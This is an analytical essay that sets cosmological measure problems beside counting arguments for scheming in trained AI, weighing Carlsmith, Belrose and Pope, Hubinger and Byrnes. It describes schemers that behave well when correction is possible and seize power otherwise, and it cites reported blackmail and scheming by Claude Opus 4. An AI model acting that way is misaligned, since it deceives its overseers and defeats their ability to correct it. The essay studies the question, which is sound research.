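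The last two rows assume that imitating a brain takes about 10^16 bits, an estimate based on the number of connections in a human brain. A century of high-definition video on several screens contains a similar number of bits. For one well-studied class of string-theory models, calculations suggest that every vacuum decays at a rate of at least exp(−10^22). That is easily fast enough to prevent domination by brains like ours, but not fast enough to rule out domination by either kind of computer. De Simone and colleagues conclude that Boltzmann brains do not rule out the scale-factor cutoff but that "the situation remains uncertain".

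Linde and Noorbala are more pessimistic. If each unexplored vacuum had a 50% chance of decaying fast enough, the chance that all of them did would be exponentially small, because there are so many. But they say they chose 50% only because they don't know the answer, which is the principle of indifference again, in its crudest form. The argument also treats the vacua as independent, although a common physical mechanism could make all of them decay quickly.

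### How much room there is between the two failures

In the family of clocks with the adjustable number β, the value of β determines which of these problems a cutoff has. Linde and Noorbala report that cutoffs with β above zero have the youngness paradox, while those with β below zero have an "oldness" problem, in which most life exists in cold, empty space. Only scale-factor time, with β = 0, avoids both.

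We can estimate how quickly the youngness paradox returns. For a clock in this family, the advantage of observers who evolve a billion years sooner is roughly

exp[0.2 × (H_max/H)^β]

where H is our present expansion rate and H_max is that of the fastest vacuum. If H_max is near the Planck rate, their ratio is about 10^61. At β = 1 this gives the exp(10^60) of the proper-time cutoff, and at β = 0 it gives 1.2, which matches the mild bias of scale-factor time. At β = 0.05 the advantage is already around 10^100. At β = 0.02 it is about 30, and at β = 0.01 it is a little over 2.

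An error of 0.01 in β would not matter on this test, though other tests may be stricter. But even a range of that size is narrow for a number that could have had any value.

### The cosmological constant

The scale-factor cutoff has also had a success, which concerns the cosmological constant, Λ, the energy of empty space. Its observed value is 123 orders of magnitude below the one physicists would naturally expect. In 1987 Steven Weinberg suggested that if Λ varies across a multiverse, observers will find a small value because galaxies can't form where it is large. In 1998 astronomers discovered that the universe's expansion is accelerating, and a small positive Λ is the simplest explanation. But depending on the assumptions, galaxies might still form where Λ is a thousand times larger than ours.

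De Simone and colleagues calculated what the scale-factor cutoff predicts. They assumed that the number of observers is proportional to the amount of matter in galaxies of at least a trillion solar masses, and that observers take 5 billion years to appear after a galaxy forms. They also assumed that all values of Λ in the relevant range are equally common among new pockets. This last assumption has a basis beyond indifference, because the range that allows life is a tiny part of the range the theory allows, and a smooth distribution hardly varies across such a small interval. Other physicists checked this argument in simple models and found that it often holds.

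The cutoff matters because a pocket with a larger Λ starts to expand exponentially sooner. Scale-factor time measures expansion, so such a pocket reaches the cutoff after fewer years, and fewer observers have time to evolve. This makes values more than about ten times the observed one very unlikely. If we consider only positive values, the prediction fits the observed value very well.

The scale-factor cutoff's prediction is less clear-cut for negative values of the cosmological constant, Λ, which make space eventually collapse. If life can arise right up to the end of the collapse, negative values get most of the probability, and the value we observe is just within two standard deviations of the mean. If life becomes impossible once the collapse begins, the fit is very good. De Simone and colleagues suspect that the second assumption is closer to the truth. Freivogel was more worried in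 2011, because he saw a strong tendency to predict a negative Λ in both the scale-factor cutoff and its main surviving rival, light-cone time.

The prediction for Λ also depends on how the cutoff treats collapsed regions such as galaxies. The successful calculation treats each pocket as if it expanded evenly, although galaxies have stopped expanding. *Properties of the scale factor measure* (2008) found that the prediction agrees roughly with observation if we ignore collapsed regions, but that the rule De Simone and colleagues had proposed for those regions leads to a much larger Λ. This is probably because scale-factor time almost stops inside a galaxy, so the cutoff no longer removes the observers who evolve late. There are several possible rules for collapsed regions, so the agreement depends partly on choosing a suitable one.

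The stationary measure predicts other constants poorly because it strongly favours pockets that inflate for longer. The properties of the field that determine how long inflation lasts also affect the density contrast Q, which describes how uneven the early universe was. The measure therefore strongly favours very large or very small values of Q, and likewise of the strength of gravity. But the values we observe are in the middle of the range that allows life.

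Linde and Noorbala describe how a pocket might be so large that it contains most of the observers, even though life is extremely unlikely in any given part of it. They cite several possible solutions. The problem doesn't arise under the scale-factor cutoff, because the extra volume and the penalty for expanding more almost cancel.

### A sleeper who learns nothing

Guth and Vanchurin found a different kind of problem, which doesn't depend on astronomical observations. In a slightly simplified version, an experimenter flips a fair coin without showing it to her subject. He then sleeps for a minute if it landed heads, or an hour if it landed tails. When he wakes, he can't tell how long he slept. How likely is it that he slept for only a minute?

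To answer with a cutoff, we count the awakenings before it. Suppose the number of such experiments in the multiverse doubles every 59 minutes, and 2,000 of them began at least a minute before the cutoff. Half of their coins landed heads, so 1,000 short sleepers have woken. Only 1,000 experiments began at least an hour before the cutoff, so 500 long sleepers have woken. Of the 1,500 awakenings, 1,000 followed a short sleep, so the probability of a short sleep is 2/3. If the number of experiments grows by a factor of Z every 59 minutes instead, the probability is Z/(Z + 1). A later cutoff multiplies all the counts equally, so the probability stays the same.

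Before going to sleep, the subject would have put the probability at 1/2. He was sure that he would wake up, so he learns nothing about the coin by waking, yet the probability has changed. If he goes back to sleep and wakes again just over an hour after the coin flip, the probability changes back to 1/2 by the same kind of counting.

*Eternal inflation predicts that time will end* (Bousso, Freivogel and colleagues, 2010) resolves the paradox by treating the cutoff as a real end of time. Half of the long sleepers in the example are still asleep at the cutoff, so they would never wake up. Waking up is then evidence of a short sleep, because it was certain after a short sleep and had a probability of only 1/2 after a long one. By the ordinary rules of probability, the chance that someone who wakes up had a short sleep is (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/4), which is 2/3.

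The same reasoning applies to us, because a fixed share of observers reach the cutoff during their lives, however late it is. Bousso and colleagues calculated a 50% chance that time will end within the next 3.7 billion years under the causal patch or light-cone time, and within about 3.3 billion years under the scale-factor cutoff. Under proper time, it would almost certainly end within the next second. Under the causal patch or light-cone time, we could never see time end for anything else, because our own time would end before any sign of it reached us.

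Bousso and colleagues argue that the cutoff is more than a device for counting, so the people who run into it can't be dismissed as an artefact. They imagine two civilizations that grow exponentially. In one, births stop on a certain day and everyone already alive lives out a normal life. In the other, a comet kills everyone on that day. Up to any earlier date, the two histories look the same, and both include people whose lives are not yet complete. Only the full history can show whether those people will die early. But an endless multiverse has no full history with definite proportions, which is why cosmologists needed a cutoff in the first place. Bousso and colleagues conclude that the cutoff defines the group being counted rather than taking a sample from a larger one.

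They say that anyone who denies that time will end must reject at least one of three assumptions: that inflation is eternal, that a purely geometric cutoff defines probabilities, and that probabilities are the relative frequencies of events within the finite region the cutoff selects. They don't claim to know that time will end.

Guth and Vanchurin think we can keep all three. They compare the multiverse to the positive integers, which we can define by a rule that doesn't mention a cutoff. If we stop at any large number N, about half of the integers up to that point can't be doubled without going past N, but every integer can be doubled in the full set. In the same way, some observers are still alive at any cutoff, but once we take the limit, no observer is cut off.

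Guth and Vanchurin then explain the sleeper's probability of 2/3 without assuming that time ends. Suppose every experiment produces two reports, one sent after a minute and one after an hour. In a growing multiverse, more of the early reports arrive on any given day, because they come from more recent and therefore more numerous experiments. The two kinds are equally common when listed in the order people write them, but there are two early reports for each late one when they are listed in order of arrival. Both lists contain the same infinite set of reports, just as the integers can be listed with two odd numbers for each even one. Guth and Vanchurin call this effect time-delay bias, and they show that it leads to consistent bets. Odds of two to one are fair if the sleeper settles the bet as soon as he wakes, and even odds are fair if he settles it at a fixed time after the coin flip.

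This reply seems to succeed against the claim that a cutoff forces time to end, but it is less successful at explaining why the sleeper should believe the answer 2/3. He receives only one report, not a stream of them, and he has no way to tell from his situation which ordering to use. Guth and Vanchurin admit that they offer a prescription for defining probabilities and know of no physical mechanism that would make it the right one. They also grant that the end of time might have an advantage here, since spacetime would then be finite and we could simply count.

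Neither reading conflicts with anything we have observed. Under the scale-factor cutoff, Z differs from 1 by only about 3 parts in 10^14 for the 59 minutes in the example, so no experiment could detect the bias. The paradox leaves us to choose between two uncomfortable beliefs, and Freivogel calls it a matter of judgment whether this makes all geometric cutoffs unsatisfactory. The difficulty also applies to the cutoff's success with Λ. Bousso and colleagues point out that the causal patch predicts the right value only because it leaves out people who live long after Λ comes to dominate the universe's expansion, and on their reading, time has ended for those people.

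### Can a measure fit anything?

If cosmologists are free to choose a measure by looking at its predictions, they could presumably find one to fit any observation. The fit would then not be evidence about the multiverse.

Bousso, Freivogel and Yang would reply that physicists test all theories this way. A simple curve is good evidence if it goes on to fit new data points, even though one can also draw a curve through any set of points. They accept that simplicity is partly subjective, but they think we can usually recognize a simple theory.

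Their reply is convincing where cosmologists fixed the rule before working out the prediction. Scale-factor time dates from 1993, long before anyone used it to calculate Λ, and it contains no number that one could adjust to get the right answer. The reply is weaker where cosmologists repaired a measure after it failed. Bousso, Freivogel and Yang describe a measure that originally predicted, with probability 1, that we are Boltzmann brains. A refined version avoided this, but they complain that the change makes the measure more complicated and seems ad hoc. The choice of a rule for collapsed regions raises the same worry about the scale-factor cutoff.

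Even when the rule is fixed in advance, we learn much more from a failed test than from a passed one. The proper-time cutoff makes our observations so improbable that no plausible mistake about planets, evolution or the early universe could explain the mismatch. When a measure passes, the strength of the evidence for it depends on how much its prediction differs from those of its rivals. If one measure gives what we see a probability of 30% and another gives it 10%, the observation favours the first by a factor of 3. For Λ the differences are modest. The causal patch suppresses large values in much the same way as the scale-factor cutoff, and even an older measure in which every pocket evolves forever puts the observed value less than two standard deviations from the mean, if we consider only positive values.

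A failed test also doesn't show which assumption was wrong. Every prediction combines a measure with a theory of the possible vacua and the assumption that we are typical. If some vacuum turned out to make Boltzmann brains faster than it decayed, most cosmologists would blame the measure. But De Simone and colleagues note that someone who already trusted the scale-factor cutoff could instead conclude that all vacua must decay quickly. The youngness paradox is harder to blame on the theory of the vacua, because exponential growth produces it in almost any such theory. To keep a measure that leads to the paradox, one would have to give up typicality or eternal inflation itself. Freivogel thought that even the proposals that had survived by 2011 could easily fail as physicists learned more about string theory.

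## Do counting arguments about AI goals make false predictions too?

Belrose and Pope argue against the counting argument for schemers much as cosmologists argued against the proper-time cutoff. They take a natural-looking way of counting, work out what it predicts about ordinary neural networks, and point out that real networks behave differently. Whether this refutes the argument depends on what its defenders are counting, and they don't all count the same thing.

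### Carlsmith's two arguments

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) asks what goal a trained model probably has, assuming that it pursues goals, understands the training process and performs well. Suppose developers reward the model for collecting gold coins during an episode, the period over which training pushes it to do well. The model might want gold coins in the episode, as intended, or something that nearly always comes with them, or the reward itself. Or it might be a schemer, with a goal that extends beyond the episode, and collect coins only as a step towards power.

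Carlsmith sets out what he calls the strict counting argument:

1. A non-schemer needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward.
2. A schemer can have a very wide range of goals, as long as scheming is a good way to pursue them.
3. So more possible schemers than possible non-schemers earn high reward.
4. Other things being equal, then, SGD will probably select a schemer.

People who think scheming is a good strategy usually argue that training does little to change a model that already performs well, so the model's goal survives until the model can act on it. Carlsmith isn't sure the strategy works, because training might keep changing the goal anyway, or the model might expect to have too little power in the future to make waiting worthwhile.

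Carlsmith's main doubt is about the last step. That step follows if SGD is equally likely to select each individual model, but schemers and non-schemers differ in ways that may affect which of them SGD favours. Carlsmith compares this to guessing where Bob went to eat in a town with ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. If the town has no other restaurants, the probability that Bob ate Chinese food is 10/11 when every restaurant is equally likely, and 1/2 when the two cuisines are equally likely. When we don't know Bob's taste, Carlsmith is tempted to move towards 1/2, though he thinks the number of restaurants still matters somewhat. He also notes that the space of possible goals seems to be infinite, so the argument needs a measure and not just a count.

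Even a very lopsided count can be easy to overcome. Carlsmith gives a made-up example with 2^100 schemer goals for every non-schemer goal. If each step of SGD can at least halve the number of goals still possible, 100 extra steps would offset that ratio, and a large training run may have more than a million steps. The example works only if those extra steps remove schemers faster than non-schemers. The counting argument assumes that both earn high reward, so some other difference has to separate them. Carlsmith's main candidate is the extra reasoning a schemer has to do about when to behave and when to defect, which may hurt its performance.

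Because of these doubts, Carlsmith gives more weight to a "hazy counting argument". There seem to be lots of ways for a model to become a schemer and still earn high reward, so unless we have a strong reason to think that training avoids them all, we should take the possibility seriously. The number of goals still matters. A model might also behave well because it wants the staff who built it to get raises, but he gives that possibility less weight because so few goals would lead to it. He calls the argument unprincipled and informal, and admits that he may find it persuasive partly because the people around him take scheming seriously.

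Carlsmith puts the probability of scheming at about 25% for a model that is somewhat more capable than humans, pursues goals coherently, understands its situation, and was trained by standard methods on varied, long tasks. He says this is a gut estimate.

### Do schemers have simpler goals?

A related argument relies on simplicity. SGD seems to favour simple solutions, and a much wider range of goals would make a model scheme than would make a non-schemer perform well. The simplest goal that leads to scheming is therefore probably simpler than any goal that would make a non-schemer perform well, so SGD should be more likely to produce a schemer. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger has made a version of this argument.

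Carlsmith agrees that schemers can probably have simpler goals, but he thinks the advantage is very small. Any capable model has to represent concepts such as honesty and reward anyway, if only to understand its training. To adopt one of them as a goal, the model then only has to point to a concept it already has. If the model has 2^50 concepts (about 10^15), 50 bits are enough to pick out any one of them. At one parameter per bit, a schemer would save about 50 parameters at most, in a model that may have a trillion. The extra reasoning that scheming requires could easily use more than that.

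The simplicity argument also predicts, oddly, that a model's goal could be unrelated to its training. This follows if SGD strongly favours the simplest long-term goal and the route it takes to get there doesn't matter. A model that learned to collect gold coins might end up with the goal of maximizing the amount of hydrogen in the universe, if that were the simplest goal available. Carlsmith is sceptical of such predictions.

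### "Many ways to perform well"

The website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* presents a more general version of the counting argument to a wider public. According to the site, an AI might pursue something its developers never intended because there are many ways to perform well in training. For example, an AI trained to paint a barn red may come to want smooth arm movements, approving looks or bright colours, and most likely a mixture of many such things. Any of these could lead it to do so.

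This version covers every kind of unintended goal, not just schemers' goals. Carlsmith warns that the simplest arguments of this type ignore how strongly developers can select among goals. They resemble the argument that nobody will build a working car because most arrangements of car parts aren't cars. The barn example avoids that mistake because it includes only goals that lead to a red barn, but it leaves open how likely each one is.

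A reviewer of Belrose and Pope's essay brings up an experiment by Langosco and colleagues that supports part of the popular version and casts doubt on the rest. The researchers trained an AI to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the AI learned to go right rather than to the coin. But when they put the coin in random places in just a couple of percent of the training episodes, the AI learned to find it. It learned none of the countless strange rules that would also have fitted those episodes.

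### Why networks should never learn to add

Belrose and Pope construct a parallel argument about how networks handle examples they haven't seen. A network generalizes if it does well on new examples, and it overfits if it does well only on its training data. A network has to compute a fairly specific function to generalize, but it can do almost anything on new examples and still overfit. More functions therefore overfit than generalize, so by this reasoning SGD should produce one that overfits. Before deep learning, researchers commonly assumed for reasons like this that a model with more parameters than training examples would overfit.

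Their example is a network that learned to add two numbers of up to four digits from 992 training problems. Each number has 10,000 possible values, so there are 10^8 possible pairs. The sum can be anything from 0 to 19,998, so there are 19,999 possible answers. A function assigns one answer to each pair, so there are 19,999^(10^8) functions, a number with about 430 million digits. The number of functions that get all the training problems right is 19,999^(10^8 − 992), which also has about 430 million digits.

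If all of these functions were equally likely, we could learn nothing from the training data about any other problem. Among the functions that match the 992 training answers, each possible answer to the next problem appears equally often, so the chance of getting it right is 1 in 19,999. A typical function would solve about 5,000 of the remaining 99,999,008 problems. The proportion of functions that solve more than half was too small for Belrose and Pope's software to calculate, but a rough estimate by hand gives one in a number with 185 million zeros. Even after 50 million training examples, the chance of getting the next problem right would still be 1 in 19,999.

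Real networks do learn to add from such data. The count also implies that wider networks should generalize worse, because they can compute more functions and most of those are bad. But wider networks usually generalize better, as long as developers scale the training settings to suit the width.

Networks can compute functions that fit the training data but generalize badly, so their usual good generalization needs another explanation. Huang, Goldstein and colleagues showed this in 2020 by deliberately training networks to do well on one set of examples and badly on another. According to Belrose and Pope, these "poisoned" networks were almost perfect on their training data but no better than chance on further examples. In one case they scored below 53%, where guessing would give 50% and ordinary training gave 98.5%. Many of them were close to the ordinary network in parameter space, so SGD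 regularly passes near bad solutions without ending up in one. The experiment doesn't show how much of parameter space the bad solutions fill, which has to be measured separately.

### What the failure refutes

The uniform count of functions fails much as the proper-time cutoff does, by making what we observe extremely improbable. Researchers can test its predictions more directly than the one behind the youngness paradox, because they can train a thousand more networks and look at the results.

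This refutes the claim that SGD is equally likely to produce every function that fits the training data. It also removes one reason for accepting the strict counting argument, namely that equal probabilities are a safe default when we know nothing else. But Belrose and Pope also say that counting arguments are generally unsound in this field, and they put the probability that scheming will arise spontaneously in future AI systems at perhaps 0.1% or less. The failure of one measure doesn't justify such a low number. When the proper-time cutoff failed, cosmologists changed the cutoff and went on counting. Matthew Barnett, commenting on the essay, agreed that both of Carlsmith's arguments are weak, but he thought it was too early to be so confident about future systems. He added that training might reward scheming, however many goals there are.

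The hazy argument is harder to refute. Belrose and Pope construct a hazy argument for overfitting too, in which there are lots of ways to overfit, so we should have taken that possibility seriously. Carlsmith replies that perhaps we should have, before anyone knew how training would turn out. He returns to the example of Bob. If the town has many more cinemas than golf courses and we learn that Bob went golfing, we learn that he likes golf, but little about where he eats.

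This is a reasonable defence, but it works because the hazy argument predicts so little. Someone who gave overfitting a 50% chance was off by only a factor of two when networks turned out to generalize, while the uniform count was off by a factor with 185 million zeros. For the same reason, the hazy argument would gain very little support if a model turned out to be a schemer.

### Counting programs instead

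Hubinger objects that Belrose and Pope count the wrong thing. He usually has programs in mind, written as strings of bits. Suppose the training data are points on a straight line. A huge number of programs draw that line, because a program can contain any amount of text that does nothing. The mistake, he says, is to think there is only one way to learn the line, which might lead us to expect memorization because there are endless ways to memorize the points and do something arbitrary everywhere else.

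Another commenter imagines a network as a computer program that fills a one-megabyte file, or 8 million bits. Suppose a table of memorized training answers takes up half of the file. The other half can contain anything, which allows 2^4,000,000 files, including every rule for unseen examples that fits in the remaining space. Suppose also that a program for the general rule needs only 1,000 bytes, or 8,000 bits. The remaining 7,992,000 bits can contain anything, so there are 2^7,992,000 such files. The files that contain the general rule outnumber those that contain the table by a factor of 2^3,992,000. Counting programs therefore correctly predicts that networks generalize.

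We could also choose every bit of the program by flipping a fair coin. A program that needs n particular bits then has a probability of 2^−n, so each extra bit halves the probability. In the discussion of the essay, one side called this indifference because each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The other side said it is nothing like indifference because it strongly favours short programs. Both descriptions are accurate. The two sides disagree only about what should be equally likely, as in Bertrand's paradox.

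Belrose doesn't accept the change. The formal theory behind this way of counting is Solomonoff induction, an idealized prediction method that considers every possible program and can't be carried out by any physical computer. Belrose sees no reason for conclusions about it to apply to SGD, which works very differently. When someone says that there are lots of ways to scheme, Belrose asks, "With respect to which measure though?" The claim has to mean that schemers have a large measure among possible networks, which someone could check empirically.

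Nobody seems to have made that calculation for schemers. In a 2022 talk, Hubinger compared well-behaved models to Jesus Christ, Martin Luther and Blaise Pascal, with Pascal as the schemer. He said there is essentially only one Christ, because there is only one way to want exactly what God wants, but several Luthers, because they can point to the Bible in different ways. He can't be literally counting parameter settings, because many settings give the same function, so there would be a vast number of Christs too. To compare the three kinds that way, we would need to know how much of parameter space each fills. Hubinger says he has no airtight mathematical proof that deception is likely in neural networks, and he defends only the basic style of reasoning.

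### A test that schemers would pass

In a later discussion of the essay, the researcher Steven Byrnes argued that the count that explains generalization also favours bad goals. If a program contains the words "The goal is helpfulness", every letter has to be correct. If it contains only "The goal is" and then reads whatever is next in memory, fewer letters have to be correct. Most copies of that second program will have a goal other than helpfulness.

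Training may not remove those copies. Byrnes points out that if the model is capable enough to scheme, every goal fits the training data, because giving the right answers is the best way to pursue almost any goal. A schemer would also do well on new test questions. If an honest model and a schemer would both score 98%, we can't use that score to tell which one we have. Ordinary generalization is therefore very weak evidence against schemers, although it is overwhelming evidence against a uniform count of functions.

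Byrnes's argument applies only to models that can scheme. A network that adds numbers can't, and neither can the AI in the coin game. Byrnes accepts this, and he isn't sure that scheming is a good way to think about the best current language models. He agrees that counting arguments give negligible evidence of disaster if something else rules out scheming. He also grants that deception takes more computation than honesty, because the model has to keep track of both the truth and its story, though he thinks this might hardly matter.

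His example also assumes that the goal is still random when the model becomes able to scheme, which seems doubtful. Until a model understands that it is in training, its goals affect its performance, and Carlsmith notes that during this period training penalizes any long-term goal that lowers its reward. Language models also learn from vast amounts of human writing before developers train them to be helpful. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that this plausibly gives them many human-like concepts, including helpfulness, very early. Training would therefore have had a long time to shape whatever served as a model's goal before the model could scheme.

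### Are goals parts of a model or descriptions of it?

Byrnes's example treats the goal as a separate part of the program that we could replace without changing anything else. Belrose and Pope use the term "goal realism" for the view that goals are basic and explain the rest of a model's behaviour. They prefer "goal reductionism", the view that a model learns many habits for different situations and a goal is a convenient way for people to summarize what it does.

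The dispute could decide what we should count. The philosopher Michael Huemer has proposed applying the principle of indifference only to the things that explain the others. If goals explain behaviour, we could give equal probability to different goals but not to different behaviours. The argument about overfitting would then fail, because it counts behaviours, while the argument about schemers might survive. Belrose and Pope reject the principle even in this restricted form. Belrose explained that they also attacked goal realism to block this defence of the counting argument.

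One of their reasons for reductionism is that a model with a replaceable goal, which could pursue any goal equally well, would have to keep a lot of knowledge that is useless for its present task. Training usually works better when the whole network can specialize.

Belrose and Pope also argue that a goal inside a system need not be the goal of the system. They imagine a hospital planner in which a language model proposes many plans for an operation and a second network chooses the one least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. If the second network could choose from an unlimited number of plans, it might pick one in which the staff clean the operating room forever and never operate. They see no reason to think it would pick a plan to blackmail the hospital's managers, because such a plan wouldn't have the simple features that marked a plan as safe in the training data.

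Their last example is a frog that snaps at flies. Flies are small black dots, so we could also say it snaps at small black dots. The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought that evolution could not select one of these aims over the other, and took this as an objection to the theory of natural selection. Belrose and Pope reply that there is no further fact about what the frog is really aiming at, and that all that matters in practice is that it catches flies in the situations frogs encounter.

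Several commenters on the essay were not convinced. One pointed out that a chess program could be described by a giant table of its moves in each position, but that describing it as trying to win is much more compact. Another noted that people seem to have internal goals, and that people do scheme. Even if no distinct part of the brain stores goals, some changes to the brain would make a person coherently pursue different ones. Anyone who argues that AI models won't scheme therefore has to explain how they differ from us.

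Reductionism probably helps Belrose and Pope less than they suggest. We can describe a scheming model without mentioning inner goals, as one that behaves well whenever people could correct it and seizes power when it would succeed. The training data contain many examples of the first kind of situation and perhaps none of the second. Belrose and Pope accept that we can't use reductionism to predict which learned habits will prevail in situations unlike the training data. The same problem arises with the frog, whose two aims lead to different results when someone dangles a black bead in front of it. But reductionism does remove the list of goals counted in the strict argument. We would instead have to ask how training affects behaviour in one rare kind of situation, which we can't answer by counting possible goals.

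### Correction or rescue

Hubinger's talk came two years before the essay, which partly answers the suspicion that counting programs is an excuse made after the count of functions failed. One commenter also points out that nearly all earlier arguments of this kind mention "complexity" and "bits", which suit programs better than functions. There is an independent reason to count programs too. Training adjusts parameters, so parameter settings are closer than functions to what SGD selects, and programs with idle parts somewhat resemble parameter settings. But researchers had known for years that networks generalize, so a measure that agrees with this only explains a known fact. Byrnes's argument also depends on a goal with random contents, which the success at explaining generalization doesn't support.

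Some defenders of counting arguments say that the choice of measure hardly matters, because good goals make up a tiny share of possible goals under any reasonable measure. In a reply to a commenter on *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026), its author called this claim "a counting argument about counting arguments". The author suggests that most DNA sequences that could produce an animal as intelligent as a mouse would produce one without legs, yet it isn't hard to create conditions in which legs reliably evolve. The claim that every reasonable measure agrees may still be true, but someone would have to do the calculation under several measures to show it, as with the similar claim about inflation near inflection points.

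The arguments also lead to different predictions about models that end up with unintended goals. If a goal is random content in a slot, training runs that differ only in their random starting values should produce models with unrelated goals. If SGD strongly prefers the simplest goal, those runs should all produce the same very simple goal, even if it has no connection to the training. If goals are summaries of learned behaviour, they should resemble something in the training data, just as going right resembled going for the coin. The coin experiment supports this last prediction, but only for an AI that couldn't scheme.

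Carlsmith's point about extra reasoning suggests a test for more capable models. He thinks developers could make this reasoning a greater disadvantage by putting models under time pressure during training. If he is right, training under tight time limits should produce fewer schemers, whereas a bare count of goals predicts no difference. To run the test, researchers would need a way to recognize a schemer that is trying to look honest.

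The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* suggests looking at unusual situations, because a truly helpful model and one with stranger drives would behave alike in ordinary ones. *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?* cites blackmail and scheming by Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in 2025. Such cases are evidence that training doesn't reliably produce the behaviour developers want. They are weaker evidence for the counting argument. Blackmail would help with many different goals, but models could also have learned it from human writing, where it is common.

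Another page on the site, *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, discusses a 2025 experiment in which Betley and colleagues trained language models to write flawed code. The models then also declared themselves Nazis and behaved badly in other ways. The page treats this as a small piece of good news, because if bad behaviours occur together, good ones may too. A measure that gives every combination of drives the same probability offers no reason to expect such correlations. But the page applies the good news only to relatively weak AI systems, before they become dangerous. That claim would be a testable prediction only if the page stated in advance how capable a model must be before good behaviours stop occurring together.

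## Does the space of trained models need a cutoff?

Belrose asked which measure people have in mind when they say there are lots of ways to scheme. Since training adjusts a model's weights, an obvious answer is volume in parameter space, which has one dimension for each weight. We would compare the volume that schemers fill with the volume that honest models fill. But both volumes could be infinite, and then we would need a cutoff, as cosmologists do.

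### Endless copies of the same network

Some weights have no effect on what a network does. Scherlis and Belrose found this in a small network that reads handwritten digits. Several pixels were never used in the images they tested it on, so the weights attached to those pixels did nothing. The outputs would be the same whether each of those weights was 1 or a trillion.

Weights that affect a network's output can also change together without changing that output. A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. If we double all the weights going into such a unit, its output doubles. If we also halve the weights going out of it, the next layer receives the same input as before. The same is true if we multiply the incoming weights and divide the outgoing weights by any other positive number.

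Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, used this symmetry against the popular idea that networks generalize well when they lie in a large region of low loss. They proved that in a simple ReLU network every such region has infinite volume. The proof starts with a small box of settings around the trained network, with volume v, in which the loss hardly changes. We multiply the first layer's weights by α and divide the second layer's by α. The box moves, but the networks in it still compute the same functions. If the layers have n₁ and n₂ weights, the new volume is

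v × α^(n₁ − n₂)

If the layers differ in size, we can make this volume as large as we like by choosing α. If they are the same size, the volume stays at v, but a large enough α moves the box clear of its old position. Repeating the step gives infinitely many separate boxes of volume v, all in one connected region, so the region's volume is infinite. Dinh and colleagues concluded that this kind of volume can't rank solutions, because it is infinite for all of them.

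Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, have similar symmetries. A transformer computes how relevant each earlier word is by comparing "queries" with "keys", each computed with its own matrix of weights. *Parameter Symmetry Potentially Unifies Deep Learning Theory* (2025) points out that we can multiply one of these matrices by any invertible matrix, and the other by the inverse of that matrix, without changing the comparison. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) describes another family of symmetries like this in the matrices that pass information on after the comparison.

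### An example with three weights

Suppose a model has only three weights. Kind A needs two of them to be within 0.1 of zero, so each has a window of width 0.2, and the third weight can be anything. Kind B needs one weight to be within 0.001 of zero, a window of width 0.002, and the other two can be anything. Both kinds have infinite volume. If we count only settings in which every weight lies between −L and L, we get

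volume of A = 0.2 × 0.2 × 2L = 0.08L

volume of B = 0.002 × 2L × 2L = 0.008L²

B / A = 0.1L

At L = 1, A is ten times larger than B. At L = 100, B is ten times larger than A.

Cosmologists would move the cutoff outward and take the limit. That limit exists here, but it isn't much use. B ends up with practically all the volume, however narrow its window is, because it leaves more weights free. A developer whose weights stay between −1 and 1 has no reason to care about the limit.

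The widths of the windows act as a second cutoff, because they depend on how closely a model has to match the behaviour we are looking for. Suppose L = 1 and we demand a closer match, so that all the windows become ten times narrower. A then shrinks by a factor of 100 and B by a factor of 10, which makes them equal. If the windows become ten times narrower again, B is ten times larger than A.

This is only an illustration. Nobody knows how many weights can vary freely in an honest model or a schemer, or how precisely the others must be set.

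### Measuring the region around a trained network

Scherlis and Belrose measured local volume, the size of the region around a trained network in which other networks behave almost the same way. They compared behaviour using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two networks give the same probabilities to every possible output and grows as the probabilities differ more. For their main results, a network counted as behaving almost the same if its average divergence from the trained one was below 0.01 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits).

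For Pythia 31M, they took this average over 20 passages of text, so two models that differ only in rare situations could lie in the same region. This doesn't matter much for measuring a model's complexity, but it would matter for measuring schemers.

The region also has to be a star domain. A network is in the region only if every network on the straight line between it and the trained one also behaves similarly enough. This leaves out most rescaled copies, because rescaling follows a curve. Suppose two weights affect the output only through their product, and both are 1. Changing them to 10 and 0.1 keeps the product at 1. But halfway along the straight line they are 5.5 and 0.55, and their product is about 3, so the network there behaves too differently and the copy is excluded.

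Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) note in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* that this method always underestimates the true volume, which is often infinite. They still think local volume may be more meaningful, because networks in the full region can perform very differently on new examples.

A star domain can still be infinite, because the weights attached to unused pixels can grow without limit along a straight line. Scherlis and Belrose therefore replaced ordinary volume with the Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, used to set a network's starting weights. Parameter space then has a total size of 1, and a region's size is the probability that randomly drawn starting weights land in it.

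The answer now depends on the width of the bell curve instead of on L. In the three-weight example, a standard deviation of 1 makes A about eight times as likely as B, and a standard deviation of 100 makes B about 12 times as likely as A. But Scherlis and Belrose have a better reason for their choice than cosmologists have for most of theirs, because developers draw the starting weights from this distribution. This doesn't show that training then favours regions in proportion to their size.

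Another way to get a finite answer is to centre the bell curve on the trained network instead of on zero, as researchers do for a related measure of complexity. EleutherAI, the research group where Scherlis and Belrose did this work, mentions this option in a follow-up. The choice of centre can change the result a lot. If A's two windows were centred on 3, a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 1 would make A about 1,000 times less likely than B. Giving each kind a curve centred on its own windows would make A eight times larger than B again, but the sizes would no longer be probabilities, because there would be no single distribution to draw from.

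### Why the estimates are far too low

To estimate the size of a region, Scherlis and Belrose pick a random direction and search along it for the distance r at which the behaviour has changed too much. With n weights, ordinary volume is proportional to the average of r^n over all directions, and a modified version of this formula works for the bell curve. For Pythia, n is about 31 million, so a direction in which the region extends 1% further than in another contributes about 10^134,000 times as much. Nearly all the volume comes from the few directions in which the region extends very far, and a random sample will almost certainly miss them.

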